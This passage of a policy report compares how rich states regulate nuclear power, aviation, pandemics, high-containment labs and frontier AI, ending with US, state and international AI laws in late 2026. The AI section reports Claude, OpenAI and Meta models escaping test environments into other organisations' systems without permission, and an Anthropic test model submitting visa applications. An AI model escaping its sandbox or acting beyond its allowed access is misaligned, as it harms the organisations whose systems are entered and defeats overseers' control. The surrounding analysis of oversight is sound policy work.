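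Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Responsibility for safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, and promotion of nuclear power eventually went to the Department of Energy. But the NRC inherited much of the old commission's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old commission's attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. It also found that a similar valve failure at an Ohio plant in 1977 could have served as a warning, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

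Japan took much longer to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often moved to jobs in the industry. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the backup generators. The plant's owner, Tepco, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

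In 2012, the Japanese parliament's inquiry called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. It found that the regulators and Tepco had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but the regulators never made Tepco fix the problem. This is close to what Stigler's theory of capture predicts. Japan's income per head was about the same as America's at the exchange rates of the time, so a shortage of money doesn't plausibly explain the failure.

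Regulation alone does not explain the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator and national institutions, was closer to the earthquake, and faced a tsunami of similar height. It shut down safely, largely because its owner, a different company, had built it on higher ground.

In 2012 Japan created a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and required every reactor to meet new standards before restarting. In 2024 the authority issued its first formal refusal, barring a reactor at Tsuruga from restarting because there might be an active fault beneath it. That decision is better evidence of the authority's independence than the wording of the law that created it.

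Meanwhile the United States has moved in the other direction. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House before publishing them. In May he ordered a "wholesale revision" of the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an 18-month deadline for reviewing reactor designs. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) reports that Trump fired one of the five commissioners in June 2025, that Department of Energy officials joined a board that steers the agency's reform, and that the NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff within a year. Three current officials told Camacho that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

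The White House says that the NRC has stifled nuclear power for decades. The argument has some merit, because coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do, so blocking safe reactors can lead to deaths. But some of the changes have slowed the NRC down. Its commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, and the White House still had it the following February. The plan also brings promoters of nuclear power back into the regulator, which wouldn't be necessary if the aim were only to remove pointless rules.

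No known accident has resulted from these changes so far, and there might not be one for many years even if they are dangerous, so the available evidence is about precautions. NTI lowered the American score by 10 points, the largest fall it has recorded between editions, and gave the weakening of the NRC's independence as one reason. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that these would let plant owners greatly weaken their defences against terrorists. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, so its description is not neutral. The United States got no poorer in 2025, yet the NRC lost much of its independence in a few months, after fifty years in which that independence had seemed settled.

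### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation is the most successful case among these hazards. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was one in 13.7 million, making flying 39 times safer. Barnett suggests several reasons, including collision-avoidance systems, better training, and the work of both the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the separate board that investigates accidents.

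The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for it. Boeing's staff therefore approved much of the design of the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA's specialists understood the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

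In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots a warning and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Air Current notes that China grounded the model first. The United States followed two days later, after most other countries.

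Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and the FAA later moved to bring more independent experts into certification, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air because Boeing had left out four bolts, and investigators cited weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

In 2019 the head of the FAA defended the delegation of certification work to manufacturers, telling the Senate that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That was less than a hundredth of 1 percent of American output, or about $5.50 per person. Hiring enough good aircraft engineers would be hard whatever the budget, and Boeing's engineers would still know their own design best, but the country could have afforded far more independent checking than it paid for. It could also have afforded more drug reviewers in 1960,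 when it was the richest large country in the world and the FDA had a dozen.

When Barnett compares countries, he attributes each crash to the airline's home country, which is reasonable if he wants to advise passengers. The two 737 MAX crashes therefore count against Indonesia and Ethiopia, although an American company designed the plane and an American agency certified it. Such data can make rich countries' regulators look better than they are, because some of the people who depend on those regulators live elsewhere.

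### What differed among rich states

The United States, Canada, West Germany, Britain and Japan could all afford good regulators, so differences in income can't explain much of this history. The power to refuse approval mattered a great deal for thalidomide, but Canada's regulators had that power and didn't use it, and the FAA could have withheld approval from the 737 MAX. Expertise may explain part of the difference. The FDA's chemist could check the German documents herself, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed.

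The evidence that independence makes regulators more effective is more mixed than the nuclear cases suggest. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. The same combination discredited the Atomic Energy Commission, yet flying became much safer during those decades. One likely reason is that airlines and manufacturers lose business when planes crash, so they often want strict safety rules. Accidents were also common enough to show which precautions worked. A regulator's independence probably matters more in industries like nuclear power, where disasters are rare and companies can go for decades without suffering the consequences of their mistakes.

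Learning from accidents, however, requires investigating them. Countries have agreed by treaty to investigate air accidents and report what they find, but IATA calculates that only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023 were completed as required. The rate was 19 percent in Africa, which fits the idea that poor states lack investigators. But it was 81 percent in Russia and its neighbours, slightly higher than in North America (78 percent) or Europe (75 percent). Accident investigation is also one of the weakest areas in ICAO's audits, with an average score of 56 percent, compared with 69 percent for aviation oversight as a whole.

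Cases such as thalidomide, Fukushima and the 737 MAX can show how rich states fail, but not how often. They are famous because something went badly wrong, or nearly did, while drugs that competent reviewers reject as a matter of routine get little attention. Rich countries also have more chances to fail because they invent more drugs and run more reactors. Hindsight can mislead investigators too, since a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. These cases therefore refute the claim that wealth is enough to produce good regulation, but not the weaker claim that it helps, which the aviation data support.

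### How much of the long-run gain came from wealth

The risk of flying has fallen by about 7 percent a year since the late 1960s, while world income per head has grown by about 1.5 percent a year. By a rough calculation, income growth could explain less than a third of the fall in risk. From 2008 to 2017, flights in the long-rich countries were 27 times safer than those in less developed ones. If the long-rich countries were ten times as rich, and income accounted for the whole difference in safety, each 1 percent of extra income would cut the risk by about 1.4 percent (log 27 / log 10 = 1.43). Income growth would then have reduced the risk by about 2 percent a year.

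The rest must have come from improvements that made flying safer at any given income, such as better engines, navigation and training. MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* quotes Barnett as saying that the risk in today's higher-risk countries is about what it was in the safest countries 40 or 50 years ago. Those countries didn't have to become as rich as the United States was in 1970, because they could buy planes and copy rules that richer countries had already paid to develop. So wealth may matter more than the calculation suggests, but partly through the wealth of the countries that developed those planes and rules.

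A country can copy those rules only after someone has learned what they should be. Regulators have had unusually many chances to learn in aviation, where IATA counted 51 airline accidents in 2025, most of which killed nobody. They have had fewer in nuclear power, with only a handful of meltdowns at commercial plants in seventy years.

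## Pandemic preparedness and laboratory safety in rich states

Serious pandemics are also rare, so governments usually have to judge their readiness by their laboratories, staff and plans. In October 2019, about two months before the COVID-19 outbreak became known, two American organisations published a ranking of almost every country's preparedness based on this kind of evidence. Researchers could then compare the ranking with how countries fared in the pandemic.

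### What the ranking measured

NTI, which also rates nuclear security, produces the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers used only public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The index had six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covered wider conditions such as political stability and government effectiveness.

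Richer countries scored higher on the first Global Health Security Index, but not very high. The average for all countries was 40.2 out of 100. The 60 high-income countries averaged 51.9, so the other 135 averaged about 35. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that the United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second. The United States did worst in the risk environment category, where it ranked 19th.

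Most of the questions were about what a country had in place, because few governments had shown that any of these measures worked. In fewer than 5 percent of countries, the researchers found a rule requiring yearly tests of the centres that would run an emergency response.

### Trust predicted infections better than preparedness did

The first studies to compare the Global Health Security index with COVID-19 outcomes did not find that higher-scoring countries did better. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that scores were unrelated to how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. Some other studies found more reported deaths in countries with better scores.

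Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) published a more thorough analysis, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, in the Lancet, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. They estimated what each figure would have been if all countries had been alike in ways that governments can't quickly change. These included income, altitude and the seasonal risk of pneumonia for infections, and income, age and body weight for deaths per infection. They then compared the adjusted figures separately with each of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

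Neither the index nor a similar evaluation by the World Health Organization (WHO) was associated with either outcome. Electoral democracy and government effectiveness, two of the general institutions that wealth is supposed to improve, were not associated with them either. Countries with less corruption had fewer infections, and the association was even stronger for countries with more trust. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 percent.

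That 40 percent figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Trust in other people is highly correlated with low corruption and low income inequality, so it may partly reflect their effects. It also had no association with the death rate among infected people. The infection figures are modelled estimates that range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained.

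### Why correcting the death counts changed the result

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the index. It covered 183 countries and corrected for two things that made rich countries look worse than they were.

The first is under-reporting. A country that tests little will record few COVID-19 deaths. Better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their infections, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. Ledesma and colleagues therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. By the end of 2021, countries had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths, but *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts excess deaths at 18.2 million.

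The second is age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died at the same rate as that age group in the United States, then divided actual excess deaths by that number.

Reported COVID-19 deaths can make a rich country seem to have done worse than a poor one even when it did better for its age structure. Suppose each country has 10 million people, and the rich one reports 10,000 deaths while the poor one reports 1,000. Excess deaths are 11,000 and 6,000, which narrows the gap. At American age-specific death rates, the rich country's older population would have suffered 20,000 deaths and the poor country's younger one 3,000. The ratio of excess deaths to deaths expected at American rates is therefore 0.55 in the rich country and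 2 in the poor one, so the poor country did nearly four times worse for its age structure.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was slightly positive (0.11) before correcting for age and clearly negative (−0.39) afterward. With income held constant, a country that scored 5 points higher on the index had a ratio about 0.21 lower. The average ratio was 1.79.

This is a reasonable correction, but the result is fragile. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more on reported deaths. Many countries don't record deaths reliably, so every estimate for them depends on a model. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million for India alone. The income-adjusted result also missed the strict significance cut-off that Ledesma and colleagues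 set because they ran 57 tests (p = 0.0015 against 0.0009), though that is a harsh standard for the study's main test. Two of Ledesma's colleagues on the study, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 edition of the index.

Only the risk environment category predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates, and within it government effectiveness had one of the strongest associations. The most consistent predictor was therefore the part of the index least specific to pandemics, which supports the idea that general competence helps a state control a particular hazard. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same institute but found no such association. They adjusted for more differences between countries and measured infections and deaths per infection separately, and either choice could explain the disagreement.

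Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across the full sample, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was no longer significant in most years. With so few countries, they could have missed a modest effect within each group. Still, the index seems to be better at distinguishing rich countries from poorer ones than at showing which rich countries will do well.

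### What money bought and what it didn't

Wealth itself did go with fewer deaths. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, finds a rank correlation of −0.69 between income per head and age-adjusted excess mortality in a selection of countries. (Adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of these countries, so the correction matters less in some samples than in the one Ledesma and colleagues used.)

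It is unclear how much of the difference in deaths between advanced and emerging economies is due to health care. Jang and colleagues subtracted official COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths to estimate how many people died for other reasons, such as disrupted treatment. The remainder was close to zero in advanced economies, but in emerging ones it added about 10 percent to normal mortality in 2020 and 2021. They attribute this mainly to strained health systems. However, the remainder also includes every COVID-19 death that a government failed to record, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping.

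After adjusting for income, Bollyky and colleagues found no benefit from hospital beds, health spending or access to care. Countries with more health care than expected for their income therefore did no better, but rich countries may still have done better because they could afford more health care.

The advantage of wealth is easier to see with vaccines, because money secured doses. Many poorer countries still couldn't get enough by September 2021, so Bollyky and colleagues studied uptake only in upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Governments there also had to persuade people to take the vaccines, and people were more likely to be vaccinated where trust was high and corruption low.

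Vaccines may also help explain a reversal within Europe. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and Britain, better-prepared countries at first had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52) but by July 2021 had lower ones (−0.55). But the original pattern had already disappeared by the end of 2020, when hardly anyone in Europe had been vaccinated, so something else must have contributed.

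Differences among rich countries are the best evidence that political decisions mattered. Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan had fewer deaths than normal over 2020 and 2021. The WHO estimates that the United States had about 932,000 excess deaths, or roughly 280 per 100,000 people. Adjusted for age, it ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries. It could afford hospitals and had plenty of vaccine, so lack of money is not a plausible explanation for its death rate.

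Ledesma and colleagues blame decisions and institutions. American states followed different strategies, early rules delayed diagnostic testing, and officials gave the public mixed messages. New Zealand's government coordinated its institutions quickly and explained its measures well enough to win broad support. Geography must have helped too, since the five most successful places are four islands and Australia, which has no land borders. But Britain is also an island, and the WHO lists it among the 20 countries with the most excess deaths.

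The American tests are a good example of what the index missed. A country can have excellent laboratories and still be unable to use them in the weeks when they matter most. Adding an indicator for whether governments practise their plans may not fix this, because the index already had one, and Ledesma and colleagues found no significant association between it and deaths. Devex's *World 'dangerously unprepared' for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* notes that the makers of the index say it shouldn't be used to predict outcomes. A government can still learn from a low score what it lacks, but a high score is weak evidence that its leaders will use what they have. The same is true of indices of AI readiness.

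### Where the most dangerous pathogens are studied

Laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) have the strictest containment and handle pathogens such as the Ebola virus. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 51 in operation, with 24 in Europe, 12 in North America, 9 in Asia, 4 in Australia and 2 in Africa. Another 18 were planned or under construction, 11 of them in Asia. About three quarters of the laboratories with a known location are in cities.

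Some of the riskiest experiments, known as gain-of-function research, make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. Scientists have done such experiments in "BSL-3+" laboratories, which add precautions to those of BSL-3, but no international standard says what the extra precautions should be. The report found 57 such laboratories, 40 of them in Europe and North America.

It also scored the laws of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. Biosafety means preventing accidents, and biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results someone could use to cause harm. The table shows some of the scores.

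| Country | Biosafety (out of 20) | Biosecurity (out of 18) | Dual-use research (out of 10) | Total (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
| Britain | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| Switzerland | 16 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
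| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Well-governed, stable countries tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.61, so governance and stability account for about 37 percent of the variation in scores. But Switzerland, with almost the best governance in the group, scored below Kazakhstan and China. Saudi Arabia came last, behind much poorer Gabon and Côte d'Ivoire, though its laboratory was only planned and it may have seen little need for rules yet.

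These scores have the same weakness as the preparedness index. They count laws and regulations, and King's College London warns that they don't measure how well anyone enforces them. They can also make a country look worse than it is, because voluntary guidelines earn almost no points and a laboratory may be stricter than the law requires.

The low scores for dual-use research are harder to dismiss because they are so common among rich countries. Only Canada had a national law on such research. Taiwan had a national body to oversee it, while Britain, Germany and the United States relied on review by the agencies that fund research. Australia, France, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland had no national oversight in early 2023, though all of them could have afforded it.

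### American rules on risky research in late 2026

The United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). One federal programme controls who may possess and use listed pathogens. Most other rules apply only to research the government funds.

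In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026, replacing one from 2024. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bars agencies from funding work that both makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A new review body must examine borderline projects before they can receive money. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and those who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

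Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they issue it and the review process exists. Some infectious disease experts think the restrictions go too far. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), they say that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A rule that makes laboratories safer could therefore make a natural pandemic worse, and nobody has good figures for either risk.

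The policy also has large gaps. An institution that takes federal money must report any privately funded research of this kind, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government says it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere. The policy does not regulate most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, although a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

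The review body may be less independent than its official description as "independent third-party" suggests, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up and receive its recommendations. A similar conflict of interest led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved that September, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law.

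Much will depend on how actively the new body checks scientists' declarations. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, but the policy doesn't require it to audit any. The Global BioLabs scorecard gives two points for review by a funding agency, regardless of how many declarations anyone checks.

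## What rich AI-developing states have done about frontier systems

A government can pass many AI rules and still be unable to control a dangerous model. Useful measures of its control over frontier AI are what it can find out about developers, whether its own experts can test their models, and whether it can block a release or order a recall. The government also needs the staff, money and independence to use these powers, and the will to do so. For example, Canada's drug regulators had the power to refuse thalidomide but approved it.

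When regulation takes effect matters more for AI than it did for drugs or aircraft, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A rule that applies only from release would come too late for these cases.

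### Income and AI governance across countries

Few studies have compared how countries govern AI, and none of the main ones measures control of dangerous models. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, come closest to examining the effect of national income. They compared eight countries to explain why some concentrate AI governance in central government while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to categories such as "strong research capacity", then looked for combinations of these categories that were consistently associated with either approach.

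| Country | Income per head, 2023 | Strong research capacity | Decentralized AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $80,450 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Singapore | $70,590 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Germany | $54,800 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| France | $45,180 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Russia | $14,250 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| China | $13,390 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Brazil | $9,280 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| India | $2,540 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

One study concludes that high income leads to decentralized governance when research capacity is strong and to centralized governance when it is weak. But income adds nothing to the first result, because strong research capacity alone predicts decentralization exactly as well as the two together, with a consistency of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The typical cases of high income with weak research capacity are Russia and Brazil, which aren't especially rich.

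Sun and Chen also find that high income is necessary for decentralized governance, with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for centralized governance on the same test. Most of the eight countries count as high-income, so high income would seem necessary for almost any outcome.

The measure of decentralization has problems too. It counts the open AI models and datasets a country has produced. That number partly reflects the size of the country's AI industry, as does research capacity. This may be why China ranks as the most decentralized of the eight, even though its central government requires public chatbots to register. Sun and Chen call the first result "not robust", because under a stricter threshold it holds only for countries that also have high ethical risks. Above all, a decentralized system can be strict or lax, so the study can't show whether rich states control AI well.

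American states are easier to compare because they share a constitution and a national economy. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 385 AI bills across all 50. Richer states with Democratic governors tended to introduce many bills, as did Democratic-leaning states with younger populations, while Republican-leaning states tended to introduce few. Both combinations of traits associated with many bills on systemic governance, the category closest to oversight of developers, included high income. But high income wasn't enough on its own, since rich states with Republican governors, such as New Hampshire and Wyoming, introduced few bills on transparency.

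This fits the idea that wealth gives a government the means to regulate, while politics determines whether it does. But the study counts all bills introduced, not just those that passed, and many concern topics such as deepfakes. Texas and Utah, which both have Republican governors, have passed AI laws. California's wealth comes partly from its technology companies, so having an AI industry to regulate may matter more there than having money.

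### Why readiness for AI is different from control of it

Indices of "AI readiness" cover far more countries, and rich countries do well on them. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* looks for exceptions by comparing each country's score on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index with the score expected from its economic complexity, meaning the range and sophistication of what it produces. The index rates digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Of the 24 countries that score higher than expected, ten are rich, including Singapore, Norway and Japan. The other 14 include China, India, Ghana and Rwanda, the only low-income country in the group. The United States scores about as well as expected.

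The study doesn't show that income hardly matters, because it sets separate thresholds for different income groups, so some poorer countries qualify by outperforming other poorer countries. High-income countries still dominate the top of the index. The study also uses economic complexity as its benchmark, so it doesn't directly test whether a country does better than its income predicts.

The World Bank article concludes that regulation and ethics distinguish these countries most, citing Rwanda's Responsible AI Office and privacy law. This shows that a poor country can build some institutions cheaply. But the index measures readiness to adopt AI. Its regulation score reflects factors such as how well the legal system adapts to digital business, so a country could raise its score by making it easier for AI companies to operate. A country can have fast networks, skilled workers and modern privacy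 law without employing anyone who could tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

### The law in December 2026

The table compares the main AI-developing states on the questions about disclosure, testing and blocking. The income figures are the World Bank's for 2023, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Place | Income per head | What developers must disclose | Government testing | Power to stop a model |
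|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | $80,000 | No general AI law requires disclosure | Voluntary | None in any general AI law |
| California | Part of the US | Safety plans, serious incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | None required | None |
| United Arab Emirates | About $50,000 | Mostly voluntary principles | Through state-backed developers | Through state-backed developers |
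| Britain | $48,000 | No frontier AI law requires disclosure | Voluntary | None in any frontier AI law |
| European Union | $41,000 | Technical documents; serious incidents for the most powerful models | The Commission can evaluate models | The Commission can seek restriction or recall |
| Japan | $39,000 | Duty to cooperate with the government, without penalties | Voluntary | None in its AI law |
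| South Korea | $35,000 | Results of risk management for the most powerful models | The ministry can investigate suspected violations | The ministry can order violations to stop |
| Saudi Arabia | $29,000 | Mostly voluntary principles | Through state-owned developers | Through state-owned developers |
| China | $13,000 | Security assessment and registration of public services | Regulators can inspect | Regulators can suspend services |

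### The United States

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

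Access is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence. This part also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not meet the definition.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests having independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department help check the assessments. This would take more time and money, but these centres don't depend on funding from AI developers. Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models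 remains hidden* (2026). The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but it could still publish the rules for who runs them.

The government may have more influence in practice than the order gives it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If so, officials can already delay a model's release. But an informal veto depends on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the White House. The public can't see what standard officials apply, and the next president could drop the practice without asking Congress.

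The administration has also relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the whole system. The controls should cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

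*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later accepted. By 31 December each should hire its auditor, form a team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may also hesitate to criticise it, a conflict of interest similar to that of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking while working for Boeing.

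A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. This could give the government much more information about developers, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

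### America's testing body

The US civilian agency that assesses AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The US spends about 3 cents per person on this work and Britain roughly $1.15, although the average American income is about 1.7 times the British one. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, said that in 2025 it raised more than 12 times CAISSI's annual budget.

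The federal government can do more than the centre's budget suggests, because the NSA has far more money and many more technical experts. But the NSA's work under the order is classified and concerns hacking, so the country depends heavily on the centre for work on most other dangers and for anything the public is supposed to see.

The centre has had an unstable year. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think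 that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which is possible, since the president sets much of the country's AI policy. Without published assessments, outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

The centre also gets help from private companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it made with the centre to help agencies judge how risky a model is (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Sharing the work makes sense for a small agency, but Meta, whose models the government may want to test, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

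### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered many AI bills but has not passed a law to control frontier models. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would give the testing body a permanent basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. At about the same time, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking consensus and the president as still opposed to regulation.

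By early December there were three serious proposals for controlling frontier models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

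The SAFE AI Act goes further than the others by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, only this Act would give the state most of the powers in question over disclosure, testing and blocking, and only it has a Republican backer. But it is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

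All three bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its two-year term ends in early January 2027, and supporters will probably have to introduce them again.

### California, New York and the attempts to override them

The strongest American laws on frontier models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

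California is therefore legally entitled to more information than the federal government is. But the act doesn't let the state test a model or block its release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in under half an hour.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

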